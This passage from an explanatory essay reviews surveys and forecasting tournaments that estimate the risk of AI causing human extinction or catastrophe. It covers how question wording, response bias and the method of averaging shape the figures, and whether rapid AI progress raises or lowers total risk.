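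Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, end the American lead, and risk exposing secrets. It would also create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. A treaty between the United States and China alone would probably gain only a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so its members would have to press other countries to join and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects.

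Like the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the treaty ultimately relies on a threat to stop a dangerous project by force. It would add agreed limits and inspections, which would make it easier to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary data centre before anyone attacked it. China would have to tell the United States, which is trying to restrict its chip supply, where its chips are, and the United States would have to let China inspect its most valuable laboratories. The two governments have only begun to discuss exchanging methods for testing models, which is a much smaller step.

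## What experts and forecasters expect

Every model of when to launch superintelligence requires an estimate of the transition risk, which nobody can measure. Most of the estimates people use come from surveys of AI researchers or panels of forecasters. They range from far below 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, partly because the questions differ. Hardly anyone has asked whether superintelligence would lower the total risk.

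In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

### Hope and fear in the same people

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a poll to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the average answers in per cent.

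| Group | Extremely good | Fairly good | Neutral | Fairly bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Everyone | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

People at the AGI conferences, who mostly wanted to build general AI, gave catastrophe a higher probability than any other group surveyed did, and their probability for an extremely good result was nearly the highest. The overall figure of 18 per cent for catastrophe is probably too high for the field, because two-thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two groups from outside those conferences averaged 6 and 8 per cent.

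AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since asked a similar question of much larger samples of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median answers in the 2016 survey were a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

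In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers responded, 15 per cent of those contacted. The median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Overall, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

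Asking researchers to choose between a singularity that saves civilisation and extinction would hide this uncertainty. It would also leave out the three middle outcomes, which received 58 per cent of the probability in Müller and Bostrom's poll. An "extremely good" outcome is not necessarily safe, since a civilisation could flourish for a century and still be exposed to nuclear war.

Most researchers do not expect a sudden takeoff. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about what would follow high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than humans was 10 per cent within two years of that point and 60 per cent within thirty years.

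### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction, using three versions of the question for different respondents. In one version, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer to this version was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

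Another version asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 19 per cent. These estimates were higher than those for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways in which such advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent, but the difference suggests that naming a specific danger makes it seem more likely. The remaining version limited the question to the next 100 years, which hardly changed the answers.

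Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines turned a survey result into a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered disempowerment, so a respondent who expected people to live comfortably under machine rule could have given a high number. The answers therefore do not show how likely researchers think human extinction is.

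Wording has an even larger effect on predicted dates. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two events seem nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of almost a million between two versions of the question, and the lower ones came from the version that listed the odds of other rare events.

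AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 replies were usable. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the mean from 16 to 18 per cent. The mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift can move the median from 5 to 10.

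Researchers thought a catastrophe possible but disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked in the same survey which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower, and 29 per cent the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may have changed after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys used different questions, and the older one did not include stopping as an option.

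### Who replies

Low response rates matter if the people who reply differ from those who don't. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the invitation. If the 90 per cent who ignored the 2024 survey would have given an average estimate of 2 per cent, the overall average would be under 4 per cent instead of 18.

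Grace and colleagues correctly reply that a response rate of about 10 per cent is normal for a survey of this size, but that does not show that the respondents are typical. The researchers also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. This could be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried or because worried people think about it more.

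Other biases could push the result down. Portfolio notes that employees of leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give far higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among an audience at Harvard who answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. In February 2026, leaders and thinkers from organisations working on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

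Estimates from well-known individuals are an even more selective sample. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

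Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed both. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

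Some of the most quoted figures are for the chance of a catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. Scher and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Either description might include a collapse from which people recovered.

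### A tournament of persuasion

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to find out whether argument would bring participants' estimates closer together. The participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts on their own and then in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. The table shows their median estimates for 2100.

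| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors. The expert estimates for each cause come from specialists in that cause. The experts and the superforecasters both considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but the AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion.

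Each group could claim to know better. The experts understood the technology, but many had probably entered the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters had proved their skill, but on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and they often had a long record of similar events to learn from.

The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The groups worked together on the question but again hardly changed their estimates. Any combined estimate depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates are far apart, is about 1.5 per cent.

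### What forecasters have got right and wrong

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

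One forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey looks too slow. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Those questions may be easier than a Millennium Prize problem, so the forecast is not yet wrong.

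Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked predictions for 2025 from a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take their near-term expectations seriously, but predicting a test score a year ahead requires different knowledge from predicting how a superintelligence would treat people.

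Forecasters who expect fast AI progress do not always expect disaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Yet superforecasters in the tournament had given a much lower estimate for extinction than experts had. If forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, the danger may arrive sooner than they think, but that alone does not show how large it is.

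Even if humanity survived to 2100, we would learn little about who was right. A risk estimate of 0.38 per cent implies a 99.62 per cent chance of survival, and an estimate of 3 per cent implies a 97 per cent chance, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

### Where the two sides disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons behind such different estimates. They used three AI models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technologists. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and filled in premises the guest left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

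The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired opposing arguments and traced each disagreement to its source. About 40 per cent of the sources were beliefs about cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent were present facts and 11 per cent were values.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his optimism, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people would have to control a self-modifying system perfectly and forever, with no second chance after a failure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

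The study's main optimistic arguments are that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it. These are reasons to think AI is less dangerous than pessimists fear. They do not support the stronger claim that superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. LeCun comes closest to that claim when he compares a personal AI assistant to a spam filter, but the assistant would protect its owner from manipulation by other AI systems, not from nuclear war or a plague.

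The main arguments on either side do not address whether machines would be worthy successors, a question that depends much more on values. The small share of disagreements about values may therefore reflect what podcast guests choose to discuss. Still, so much of the dispute is about causes and forecasts, which is encouraging because research can make progress on these.

### Whether AI would lower the total risk

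Most surveys cannot answer this question because they cover only harm that AI causes. A respondent who believed that AI would prevent three extinctions for every one it caused would report only the extinction it caused. The tournament included a question about extinction from all causes, but none that compared a future with advanced AI to one without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the closest attempt, a survey of its panel in May and June 2026. The panel considered two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The table shows the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from the other figures.

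| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | about 7%* | 15% |
| Catastrophe without AI by 2100 | about 5%* | about 5%* |

If the risk from AI is 2 per cent and makes up 30 per cent of the total risk, the total is about 7 per cent. This figure is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. On these figures, rapid progress roughly doubles the total risk and leaves the risk from everything else unchanged. Experts who expected AI to prevent wars and pandemics this century should have given a lower figure for those other dangers in the scenario with rapid progress.

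The figures may hide some protective effect. Several forecasters argued that AI would become involved in almost every kind of disaster, so they may have counted a war or pandemic as AI-related even if it would have happened anyway. The rapid scenario also stops at AI that rivals the best humans, and a superintelligence might offer much better protection.

Catastrophe in this survey also falls far short of extinction. It means the death of a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, and the survivors could rebuild. Other studies use an even lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, many of them specialists in AI risk or governance. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody acted over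 the next five years. But an outcome costing more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

The panel expects much smaller benefits than Bostrom assumed. He assumed that superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a gain of ten years from rapid progress. In Bostrom's model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If a successful launch of superintelligence added ten years to that, the highest acceptable risk of death would fall from 97 to 20 per cent.

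Finally, the comparison ends in 2100, which favours slow progress. The risk from a takeoff comes mostly at the start, while the benefits could last as long as civilisation does. If the rapid world suffered no further catastrophes after 2100 and the slow world remained as dangerous as before, the slow world's total risk would pass 15 per cent around 2190. If the rapid world remained dangerous too, the slow world's total risk might never exceed the rapid world's. The experts' figures are compatible with both futures, because the panel was asked only about this century.
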